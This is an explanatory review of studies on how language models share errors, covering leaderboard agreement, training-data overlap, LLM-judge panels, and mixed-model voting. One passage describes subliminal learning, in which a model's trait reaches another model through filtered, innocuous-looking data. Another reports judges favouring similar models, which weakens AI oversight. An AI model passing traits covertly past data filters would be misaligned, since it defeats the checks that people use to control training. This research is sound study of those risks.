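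Mixing models can still help when they make different errors. In the forecasting study by Aitchison and colleagues, the best way to divide five forecasts among models was to use four different ones.

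## Hundreds of models on the same exam, and the role of shared training data

Leaderboards give many language models the same exam, so researchers can use them to measure shared errors across hundreds of models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took answers from two of them, one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, and one called HELM, run by Stanford University. For every pair of models, they looked at the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer:

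| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032, most with ten options | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042, with four options | 60% | 33% |

The chance figures assume that each model picks at random among the wrong options. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance.

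This measure, unlike the error correlation, shows whether the models' wrong answers match. That matters in a vote among many options because matching wrong votes can outnumber the correct ones.

Models can agree more often than chance for reasons other than their training. Wrong options are rarely equally tempting, and even people who had never met would tend to pick the most plausible one. Models may also favour the same answer letter when they guess. Ali (2026) found such a preference in data from 24 models in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, but the result depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so this preference probably explains little of the agreement between accurate models.

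In some pairs, the two models almost always chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The rate was 99.87% for Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. A developer who picks models from different companies may therefore end up with near-duplicates.

### Which pairs agree most

Kim and colleagues used linear regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair adds to its agreement when the other measured features stay fixed. For HELM, the fitted equation is

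$$\text{agreement} = 0.602 + 0.022\,s + 0.055\,a_1 + 0.054\,a_2 + 0.026\,a_1 a_2,$$

where $s$ is 1 if the models come from the same developer and 0 otherwise, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the models' accuracies in standard deviations above or below the average model. The Hugging Face equation has more terms, including one for a shared base architecture. The two equations imply these changes in agreement, in percentage points:

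| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation above average accuracy | +5.0 | +13.6 |

On HELM, accuracy predicts agreement far more strongly than a shared developer does. On Hugging Face, a shared developer or architecture predicts agreement somewhat more strongly than one standard deviation of accuracy in both models. One likely reason is that the Hugging Face leaderboard includes many models that individuals made by retraining someone else's base model, so two models with the same architecture are often close relatives. Models of similar size also agreed more. The measured features explain 34% of the variation in agreement on Hugging Face and 61% on HELM.

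The last term of the equation makes accuracy matter most when both models are accurate. On Hugging Face, two models that are both one standard deviation below average in accuracy agree about as often as an average pair.

Better models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes they do make are more likely to be the same. This is a problem for anyone trying to build a reliable committee from the best available models.

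### A simulated job market

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate the fit of 1,800 résumé-job pairs, made from 60 résumés and 30 job descriptions, and scored 450 of the pairs themselves. For a typical pair of models, the deviations from the human scores had a correlation of about 0.65. Each deviation is a model's score minus the same human score, so an unusual human score also shifts the models' deviations in the same direction. Here too, agreement was higher when both models were accurate, but the effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from zero.

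They then simulated firms that use these ratings to hire. In one simulation, every firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model rates highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently and at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When 20 language models ranked them, about 20% got none, which is what five or six independent firms would produce. If all the firms used the same model, the figure would be 75%. Some of this overlap is legitimate, because good judges should agree to reject an unsuitable applicant.

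Another simulation limited each firm to one hire and let applicants choose between offers. The applicants whom people had rated highest were most likely to find a job when each firm used the newest model from one of five companies. These models shared more errors than a random selection of models did, but their greater accuracy outweighed this. Of the markets that used language models, the one in which every firm used the same model was worst at hiring the top-rated applicants. Successful applicants in that market were the happiest with their jobs, because a few people received most of the offers and could take the one they liked best.

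### Goel and colleagues' measure of similarity

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a different way and found the same trend. Their measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), compares how often two models give the same answer with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

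The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over the questions. If the models choose the correct option with average probabilities $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$ and every question has $m$ options, the expected agreement is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1\bar{p}_2 + \frac{(1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)}{m-1}.$$

Suppose two models are each right on 70% of four-option questions. They are both right on 60% of the questions and both wrong on 20%, including 12% where they choose the same wrong answer. Their error correlation is (0.60 − 0.49)/0.21, or 0.52. Kim and colleagues' measure is 12/20, or 60%. For CAPA, the observed agreement is 0.72 and the expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, which gives 0.20/0.48, or 0.42. CAPA is lower than the error correlation because it counts the 8% of questions with different wrong answers as disagreement.

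Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On two large sets of multiple-choice questions, CAPA rose with accuracy. Confidence could explain part of the rise. If a model always gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 and each of three wrong options 0.2, two copies of it have a CAPA of 0 because their random draws are independent. CAPA would rise if the model became more confident in particular wrong answers. But Kim and colleagues' measure, which uses only each model's chosen answer, also increases with accuracy.

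Shared errors distort grading as well as voting. A model that grades answers from its own knowledge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. In one of Goel and colleagues' comparisons, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%). Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher scores even after adjusting for accuracy.

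The models in both studies date from early 2025 or before, and newer models have surpassed them. But in 2026, Li and Hai measured high correlations between models from different companies, which gives no sign that the overlap has gone away.

### Why separately built models converge

The most obvious common influence is the web, because competing developers collect much of their training text from the same sites. They may also use datasets with different names and nearly the same content. For example, Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages, and C4 is a filtered part of it. *LLMSurgeon* (2026), which estimates the mix of text a model learned from by examining what the model writes, could not separate the two. Treating them as different sources reduced the method's accuracy from 95% to 42%.

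Models also reproduce the mix of text they learn from. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) compared text that models generated freely with their training data and found the closest match for web content and the weakest for books. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) collected 12,000 answers about the world's writing systems from models of four families. The models gave too much weight to some of the same systems and too little to others. The paper attributes this overlap to the web text in all four families' training data.

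After learning from this text, models go through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions and give helpful answers. Developers often use similar examples for post-training and test their progress on the same public benchmarks. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rises more steeply with accuracy among models trained to follow instructions than among base models, which have not had this training. The CAPA between Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B was 0.04 for the base versions and 0.17 for the instruction-following versions. Most language models use a design called the transformer. Falcon3 Mamba does not, but it was still more similar to the Falcon3 transformer than to transformers from other developers.

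Developers also train models on the outputs of other models, a practice known as distillation. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) concluded that most of the models it tested showed a high degree of distillation, with Claude, Doubao and Gemini among the exceptions. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained a classifier to recognise which model wrote a text, then tested it on text from a model left out of its training. The classifier usually attributed text from Claude, Grok or Gemini to ChatGPT. Claude and Gemini were exceptions in the distillation study, so a similar writing style is weak evidence that one model was trained on another's outputs.

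Finally, many models start from the same base model. Their developers change some or all of its weights, but the base model's errors can remain.

### Common, family and individual errors

Some of these causes affect nearly every model, some only a family, and some only one model. We can represent this by splitting the systematic error of model $m$ in family $f$ on question $q$ into three parts:

$$e_{fm}(q) = c(q) + g_f(q) + u_{fm}(q).$$

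Here $c$ is the part that all the models share, for example because a false claim is common on the web. The part $g_f$ comes from the family's base model and training methods, and $u_{fm}$ is the model's own. If a panel has $F$ families with $M$ models each, its average error is

$$\bar{e}(q) = c(q) + \frac{1}{F}\sum_f g_f(q) + \frac{1}{FM}\sum_{f,m} u_{fm}(q).$$

If the three parts vary independently from question to question, with variances $C$, $G$ and $U$, the variance of the average error is

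$$C + \frac{G}{F} + \frac{U}{FM}.$$

Adding models from the same families reduces only the last term, while adding models from new families reduces the last two. Neither reduces $C$. Adding copies of a model already on the panel reduces none of the three terms, because copies share all of them.

The correlation between two models' errors is $C/(C+G+U)$ if they come from different families and $(C+G)/(C+G+U)$ if they come from the same one, so measured correlations reveal the sizes of the parts. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured both for 15 open-weight models from five families. They used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal calculations to tell whether it treats a claim as true. On false claims, one type of probe had an average error correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. This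 puts the common part at 26% of the variance, the family part at 10% and the individual part at 64%. A panel's error would then have these variances:

| Panel | Variance, compared with one model |
|---|---|
| Ten copies of one model | 100% |
| Ten models from one family | 42% |
| Ten models from ten families | 33% |
| Unlimited models from one family | 36% |
| Unlimited models from unlimited families | 26% |

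As with the effective number of votes, these figures describe the spread of the average vote, not how often a majority is wrong.

The lower correlation across families did little to prevent shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues counted how often two probes both accept a false claim. If their error rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, this happens with probability

$$p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

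If two models each err 20% of the time, reducing the correlation $r$ between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the chance that both err from 9.8% to 8.2%. Independent errors would give 4%. The measured rates were 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of probe, the rate was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer learns much more by testing particular pairs than by checking which company made each model.

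The effect of belonging to the same model family may be even smaller in other tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider, and Li and Hai also found no clear difference between families. Kim and colleagues found one, but on HELM it added only 2.2 percentage points to an agreement rate of about 60%.

### Separating cause from correlation

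The common part $c$ includes anything that makes models wrong together, whether or not it comes from their training data. For example, if the answer key is wrong and two models both give the right answer, they appear to share an error. This happens more often with more accurate models, so it could explain some of the link between accuracy and agreement. Tempting wrong answers to hard questions could also explain some of it, although Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on the hardest questions.

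Regression can't isolate the effect of shared training data. Two models from the same developer usually share data, code and post-training, so the developer coefficient combines the effects of all three. More accurate models tend to be larger and to have learned from more text, so their data can differ less. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that establishing causes would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which remains an open problem.

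Forecasting gives a clear example of a correlation that needs no common cause in the models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar post-training and similar architecture as possible explanations. But it defines each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Suppose forecasters who know nothing give random forecasts, independently of one another, for events that happen half of the time. If their forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the correlation between their errors is

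$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2 + 0.2^2} = 0.86.$$

The measured correlations are lower than this, so by themselves they are not evidence of shared training. The models' forecasts may well be correlated for other reasons, but testing for that requires holding the outcome fixed, just as jury theorems require independence given the true answer.

To measure the effect of shared training data, researchers have to change only the data and compare equally accurate models.

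### Experiments that change the training data

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) came close to this design with small models trained on credit and census records. Each group had two or three models that predicted different facts about the same people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. The models in a group were trained either on the same sample of people or on separate samples of the same size from the same population. Error rates were nearly identical in the two conditions, but groups that shared a sample usually had more people whom every model got wrong. Only the overlap in training data differed, so the experiment is good evidence that the overlap caused the additional shared failures.

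The difference disappeared as the samples grew, because two very large samples from one population contain nearly the same information. If this carries over to language models, two developers gain little independence by separately collecting most of the web. To gain more, they would need text from a different source, not just different pages from the same one.

Bommasani and colleagues also tested what happens when models share a base model, with mixed results. Image classifiers built on CLIP, a model trained on a large collection of captioned images, shared fewer failures than classifiers trained from scratch on one set of celebrity photographs. The researchers suspect that the classifiers trained from scratch all learned the quirks of that set, while CLIP's broader training protected against this. For both images and text, classifiers made by training only a final layer on top of a shared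 base model had more failures in common than those made by retraining all its weights.

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared the errors of 82 image classifiers. For most comparisons they used only classifiers that were right 74–78% of the time, so that differences in accuracy could not explain differences in how much the errors overlapped. They paired one standard classifier with others that had been built or trained differently. A new set of random starting weights changed the errors least, followed by different training settings, a different architecture, a different training objective and, with the largest effect, a different dataset.

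The benefit could be large. The standard classifier was right 76.5% of the time and ALIGN, its most different partner, 75.5%, but combining their predictions raised accuracy to 83.4%. The two were good at different things, and classifiers trained on different datasets tended to specialise in different kinds of image. CLIP, for example, did better on human-made objects and the standard classifier on nature. However, classifiers trained on other datasets often had other training objectives too, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from the data. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) supports a role for data. It found that training image classifiers to differ from one another seldom worked much better than training them separately, unless the method used an additional source of data.

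Experiments with language models have mostly changed the post-training data, which costs far less than training a model from scratch. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* tested the effect of synthetic data, which is text written by another model. Before the experiment, a classifier could tell which of two models had written a response 96.5% of the time. After both models had trained on the same synthetic dataset, this fell to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The shared data made the models write more alike, but the test did not measure whether it also made them wrong about the same questions.

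Learning from other models can also correct errors. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) found that this can teach models concepts missing from their own data, but can also make them more alike. In terms of the three parts, a model may lose some of its individual error and gain some of another model's, which then becomes common to both.

### Similar answers to open-ended questions

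Models also give similar answers to questions with no single correct answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 responses per request from each model. They converted each response to a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity between two different models' responses was 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

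Part of this similarity comes from answering the same request. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, paired responses that answered the same request with different ideas, and found that 20–32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so sharing a request doesn't explain all of the similarity. Without people's responses to the same requests, nobody can say how unusual the remaining similarity is. They also found that time was among the least varied of twelve topics, but 80.5% of the responses they collected from 15 newer models still compared time to a river.

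Researchers disagree about when the preference for such answers develops. According to *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), earlier work most consistently identifies post-training as the main cause of less varied output. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue instead that post-training mostly reveals and strengthens preferences the base model already has. They tested this by adding metaphors to a small post-training dataset for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Adding one example of the model's most common comparison for a topic raised that comparison's frequency to between 48% and 92%, while adding one example of its sixth most common led the model to use that comparison at most 12% of the time. One example comparing time to a sandwich had no effect, but the model did learn implausible comparisons when they were repeated five to seven times.

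In a further test, three base models from different developers each continued a text that began like a helpful assistant's reply. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. Llama compared time to a river in 87% of responses, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. The base models therefore shared some metaphors and differed by family on others before any post-training.

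This fits the evidence that post-training makes models more alike. If several base models have the same most likely answer, post-training that makes each of them give that answer more often will increase their agreement, even if the developers use different examples. But Fortier and colleagues did not change the base models' training text, so they can't say which of its features created the preferences. In a preliminary check, how often a comparison appeared in that text was not enough to predict whether models would favour it.

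### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A model's outputs can also carry information that a reader would not notice. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed every response that contained anything but numbers, then trained another model, the student, on the rest. The student sometimes came to prefer the same animal.

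If this were common, filtering data for harmful or mistaken content would not stop one model from passing its peculiarities to another. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile. It appeared when they trained a small set of additional weights, a method called LoRA, but not when they trained all of the student's weights. It also depended on the instructions given to the student. One student trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the instructions matched those used in training, but in 13% without instructions. Before training, the figure was 9%.

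The teacher and student in these experiments started from the same model, so the results are evidence about how traits pass between closely related models. They do not explain why models with different bases, such as Llama and Qwen, make the same mistakes. Even with a shared base, Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1. Overlapping training text and similar post-training are much better supported explanations for mistakes shared across model families.

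## Panels of different models that vote on the same case

Developers often have one language model grade another's answers because human graders are slow and expensive. A single grader has its own blind spots, so some developers use a panel of several models, usually from different companies. Each model judges the same case, and the most common verdict becomes the panel's decision.

### Nine judges from seven families

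In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (May 2026), Guneet Kohli of Apple measured how independent the members of such a panel are. The nine judges included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Their main task was natural language inference, using three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the better of two explanations.

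Kohli took 1,000 items from each dataset, split equally among those on which people disagreed a little, moderately and a lot. One hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct. Kohli also used 1,000 items from RewardBench, where the task is to pick the better of two chatbot answers and the correct choices come from the benchmark's own answer key.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
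|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Accuracy of the panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Baseline with independent votes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

For the baseline, Kohli simulated judges who keep their individual labeling habits but vote independently. The simulation uses how often each judge gives each label when a particular label is correct, with separate rates for the three levels of human disagreement. It draws every judge's vote at random at those rates, 10,000 times per item. Kohli grouped the simulated votes by how they split, such as 9–0 or 6–3, and recorded how often the majority was right for each split. The baseline is the average of these rates, weighted by how often the real panel produced each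 split. It shows how reliable the panel's actual margins would be if its judges were independent.

The real panel scored 8 to 22 percentage points below this baseline on the three inference datasets and 7 points below it on RewardBench. Condorcet's formula gives a simpler comparison. On MNLI, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time. Nine independent voters with that accuracy would reach a correct majority on 87% of items, 15 points above the panel's accuracy.

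The best single judge beat the panel on three of the four datasets, and the panel won on the fourth, MNLI, by two items in 1,000. Kohli identified the best judge from the same items, which slightly inflates that judge's score but can hardly explain its 6.5-point lead on SNLI. Six of the judges each lowered the panel's accuracy on MNLI. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it most, by 1.3 points. Gemini was not especially inaccurate, but its errors correlated strongly with those of Claude (0.60) and GPT-4o (0.52).

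Choosing judges from different companies did little to prevent such overlap in errors. The average error correlation was only 0.05 higher for pairs from the same model family than for other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges worth 1.9 independent votes, while an average group of seven was worth 2.1.

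Adding judges also did little. An average group of five was worth 1.96 independent votes, and an unlimited number of equally correlated judges would be worth 2.6. For nine judges, that number stayed near 2.2 when the question was reworded, the order of the labels was reversed or the temperature was raised. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.9 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. In Li and Hai's study, reasoning had made one model's repeated votes less alike, so its effect may depend on the task and on whether the voters are copies of one model.

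Several of Kohli's judges are no longer leading models. Panels of newer models may not be more independent, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors.

### Unanimous verdicts

The nine judges gave the same label on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and that label was correct on 90.9% of them. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Unanimity is therefore useful evidence, but much weaker than it would be from independent judges, whose unanimous verdicts would be wrong about 0.02% of the time rather than 9.1%.

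When judges' errors are highly correlated, the judges are more often all right or all wrong. Nine independent judges of average competence would all be right on about 3% of items and all wrong on almost none, whereas the real judges were all right on 29% and all wrong on 5%. On 29 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, they all gave the same wrong label. A developer who sends only disputed cases to human reviewers would miss those 29.

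Some of these errors are debatable. Of the 51 items, 36 came from the third of the items on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people chose the label that the panel preferred. But difficult wording can't fully explain the shared errors, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

### Comparison with people

Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth 5.8 independent votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, roughly twice what the models' votes were worth. Kohli drew the ten labels for each item from the pool of 100 and treated the labelers as interchangeable. If the usual formula applies to ten votes, the human error correlations were about 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16, well below the models' 0.33 to 0.39.

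This comparison favours people in two ways. First, the people were drawn at random from a pool, which removes any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes, whereas the same nine models labelled every item. Second, the most common human label counts as correct, so if most people misread a sentence, a panel of models that labels it properly is marked wrong. A fairer test would use the same nine people for every item and take the correct answers from another source, as RewardBench does for the models.

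### A law exam and a stock market

The 15-model vote in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, from October 2026, had more members, and their abilities varied more. It scored 84.3% on 305 four-option questions, about six points below the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fifteen independent voters with the models' average accuracy of 74.6% would have scored about 98%.

The vote beat the average model by almost ten points and outscored 11 of the 15 models. This is better evidence that the models collectively know the answers than the result the paper relies on. The paper draws that conclusion because at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 independent random guesses per question would include a right answer 98.7% of the time.

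*Unanimously Bullish* reports a more extreme overlap in stock-market calls. Zhang Qiyu of Nanyang Polytechnic in Singapore asked Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek for daily calls on 24 large US-listed stocks from February to November 2026. When all three models made a call on the same stock, all three calls were Buy about 97% of the time in calm markets and 96% after a fall. A call counted as correct if the stock moved in the predicted direction over about the next 20 trading days. The error correlation was 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with an expected 64.9% if their errors had been independent.

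Near-constant votes can produce these figures without any shared reasoning. Suppose stocks rise 60% of the time, and three voters independently say Buy at random 98% of the time. Each is right 59.6% of the time. They are nearly always right when the stock rises and nearly always wrong when it falls, so their error correlation is 0.92. Condorcet's formula predicts a majority accuracy of 64%, but the majority is right only 60% of the time, much like the real majority.

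Yet these imaginary voters are independent given the true answer, as modern jury theorems require. The theorems also require competence, which these voters lack because each has only a 2% chance of recognising a stock that will fall. A panel like this needs members that sometimes say Sell for good reasons, and you can't tell whether it has them by measuring how correlated the members' errors are.

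The record covers one person's calls in one market, mostly on technology stocks, and only 177 of the three-way calls had a known outcome. It also omits all hold recommendations. Sell recommendations made up 27.5% of all DeepSeek's calls but very few of those where the other two models also made a call, so the three-way calls may exaggerate how much the models agree.

### Whether hard questions explain the overlap

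Models can also fail together because some questions are hard. In Eckhardt and Lee's theory of separately written programs, this is the only reason that failures coincide more often than chance. If the same is true of language models, their high error correlations reflect the difficulty of the questions more than similarities between the models.

*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) supports this view with records of 395 models and 27,842 questions. The median chance-adjusted agreement between two models was 0.498 on the CAPA scale, which Goel and colleagues introduced. Zinner then fitted an item-response model, a tool from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability, each question's difficulty, and how sharply each question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. These estimates give a predicted chance that each model will get each question right.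 Zinner subtracted the predictions from the actual results and correlated the remainders for each pair of models. The median correlation was −0.018. CAPA and this correlation are different measures, so the size of the drop has no exact meaning, but the models' results seem to have almost nothing in common beyond what the item-response model predicts.

Kohli concluded nearly the opposite, that difficulty explains little of what the judges' errors have in common. In one test, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among MNLI items with similar levels of human disagreement, which preserves the effect of difficulty but removes everything else the judges share. The average correlation between judges' errors fell from 0.39 to 0.06. Kohli estimated that difficulty explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall on MNLI with items grouped into three levels of difficulty, and 13.5% with ten. Even with ten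 levels, 66–87% of the shortfall remained unexplained across the three inference datasets.

Zinner inferred difficulty from the models' own answers, while Kohli inferred it from disagreement among people. This difference alone could produce opposite results. Consider the example from earlier in the report in which each voter is right with probability 0.9 on four fifths of the questions and 0.1 on the rest. Suppose that the voters are different models, that a common misconception causes the second group of errors, and that people find all the questions equally easy. The error correlation is then 0.53. The two methods treat it as follows:

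| Source of the difficulty estimate | What the estimate detects | Correlation left after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| The models' own answers | Two groups, one easy and one hard | 0 |
| Disagreement among people | No difference between questions | 0.53 |

An analyst studying the same votes would conclude that question difficulty explains all of the models' shared errors under the first method and none of them under the second.

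Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, observed this effect in real data. They analysed the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used and also fitted an item-response model. On HELM, allowing questions to differ in difficulty removed most of the correlation between models and made some correlations slightly negative. When they fitted only OpenAI's models, the remaining correlations looked like noise, even though those models probably share much of their design and training data. Correlations among the OpenAI models appeared as they added models from other companies to the fit.

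If only OpenAI models have answered a question and all of them get it wrong, the question looks very hard. Correct answers from other developers' models show that the difficulty is specific to OpenAI's. Jo and colleagues found the same pattern with 40 random forests, a simpler kind of prediction program, trained to predict people's incomes. Shared errors are therefore hardest to detect when all the available models share them.

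They also proved that a sufficiently detailed account of difficulty can explain away any overlap. Sorting the questions by exactly which models got them right produces groups in which no model's result varies, so no correlation can remain within a group.

A less detailed account can also force the typical correlation towards zero. A standard item-response fit sets each question's difficulty so that the predicted number of right answers roughly equals the actual number. The models' deviations from the fit's predictions then nearly cancel on every question. Deviations that always add up to zero must have a slightly negative average covariance across pairs, whatever caused the errors. A median just below zero is therefore close to what the method would produce even if the models shared many misconceptions.

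Whether some pairs of models stand out from the rest can still be informative. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which covers a wider range of developers, Jo and colleagues found clusters of models that matched their developers more closely than their strengths. Zinner found clusters that hardly matched developers. But in a new panel of ten models and 1,500 fresh questions, Zinner measured a small remaining dependence of 0.068 between families.

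Kohli's method has the opposite weakness, because human disagreement is a poor guide to what models find hard. On MNLI, the judges' disagreement about an item had a correlation of only 0.30 with people's disagreement about it. When a question is easy for people but hard for every model, Kohli's method attributes the resulting errors to the judges. The explained share also doubled when Kohli used ten difficulty levels instead of three, so the three-level version missed some of the effect of difficulty.

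The choice of measure is therefore enough to explain the conflict, and it probably accounts for much of it. The two studies also used different models, questions and statistics, which may have contributed. Settling the matter would require applying both methods to the same votes.

Whether Zinner is right matters little to someone who relies on a panel's verdict. Even if models err independently once we hold difficulty fixed, adding voters doesn't help on questions that most models tend to get wrong.

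The cause does matter when deciding how to address the errors. The Colombian study examined the ten questions that models missed most often. Two depended on a government resolution that the prompt did not include, and one on a court ruling issued after the models' training. Another model would probably miss these three too, but supplying the relevant document would help any model. For two other questions, the right answer was "both" or "none of the above", and the models chose a more specific option. A model without that tendency could correct the mistake.

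### When a mixed panel helps

Pat Verga and colleagues made an early case for mixed panels in 2024. Kohli reports that they found panels of smaller models from different families outperformed single large judges across six datasets. Kohli argues that the two studies are compatible because Verga and colleagues compared their panels with the average judge. Kohli's own panel also beat its average member, getting 72.0% of MNLI items right compared with 67.5%. A panel is thus a reasonable choice for someone who can't tell which model is best, but a few hundred questions with known answers are usually enough to find a single model that does as well as the panel.

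Mixed panels do better when their members are about equally good. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* tested all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models. On average, a majority vote scored 10 percentage points below the group's best member on hard questions and 2 points below on easier ones, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones. The paper then tested six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5%, whose errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from the best model. Panels of three different models beat three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points. The advantage appeared in all 60 ways of dividing the samples, but on a set of mathematics problems it was smaller and could have been due to chance.

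Accuracy alone is a poor guide to which models should join a panel. Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time and always make the same mistakes, while two others are each right 75% of the time and err independently of all the others. A majority vote of the three most accurate models is right 80% of the time, but a majority vote of one of them and the two weaker models is right 86% of the time.

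Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, turn this idea into a selection method. They measure a vote's value by its mutual information with the correct answer, which is how much knowing the vote reduces uncertainty about that answer. The method builds the panel one member at a time and always adds the model that contributes the most new information. If $Y$ is the correct answer, $X_j$ the candidate's vote, $X_S$ the votes of the current members, and $E_j$ and $E_S$ record who is wrong, the gain is

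$$I(Y;X_j\mid X_S) = I(Y;X_j) - I(X_j;X_S) + I(E_j;E_S),$$

provided that errors are equally likely whichever answer is correct. The first term on the right is what the candidate's vote reveals on its own. The second subtracts whatever the current votes already predict about that vote. The third is positive whenever one model's mistakes help to predict another's, including when they tend to fall on different cases. A simple majority can't exploit every such pattern, so the method needs a rule that weighs each combination of votes.

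Turkmen and colleagues prove that picking the most accurate models is optimal when errors are independent. In tests with real models, their method consistently beat picking the most accurate ones, using the same number of calls, on medical questions, general-knowledge questions and film reviews. The information their method uses must be estimated from past cases with known answers, so it may choose poorly if new cases differ from them.

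### Alternatives to counting votes equally

Giving some judges more weight did little for Kohli's panel. One method estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes alone. Another weights judges by their accuracy on other items, and a third also gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap:

| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
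| Error rates estimated from votes | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weights based on accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weights based on error correlations | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |

The first two alternatives closed at most 11% of the gap to the independent baseline. Weights based on correlations closed 21% of it on RewardBench but made the panel worse on AlphaNLI, which suggests that the weights overfit the items used to set them.

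These small gains have a theoretical explanation. Turkmen and colleagues show that in the one-factor model, where all voters are equally accurate and equally correlated, even the best possible rule has the same remaining error as a simple majority once the panel is very large. Weights can help only to the extent that voters differ.

Any method that picks one of the members' answers also has limited accuracy, because it can't be right when every member is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* measured this limit with 67 models. On 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, all 67 were wrong, so no vote or selection rule could score above 94.8%. The one-factor model, set to match the measured correlations between pairs, predicted that all would fail on only 2.1%. Estimates based on correlations between pairs can therefore seriously understate how often every member of a large panel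 is wrong.

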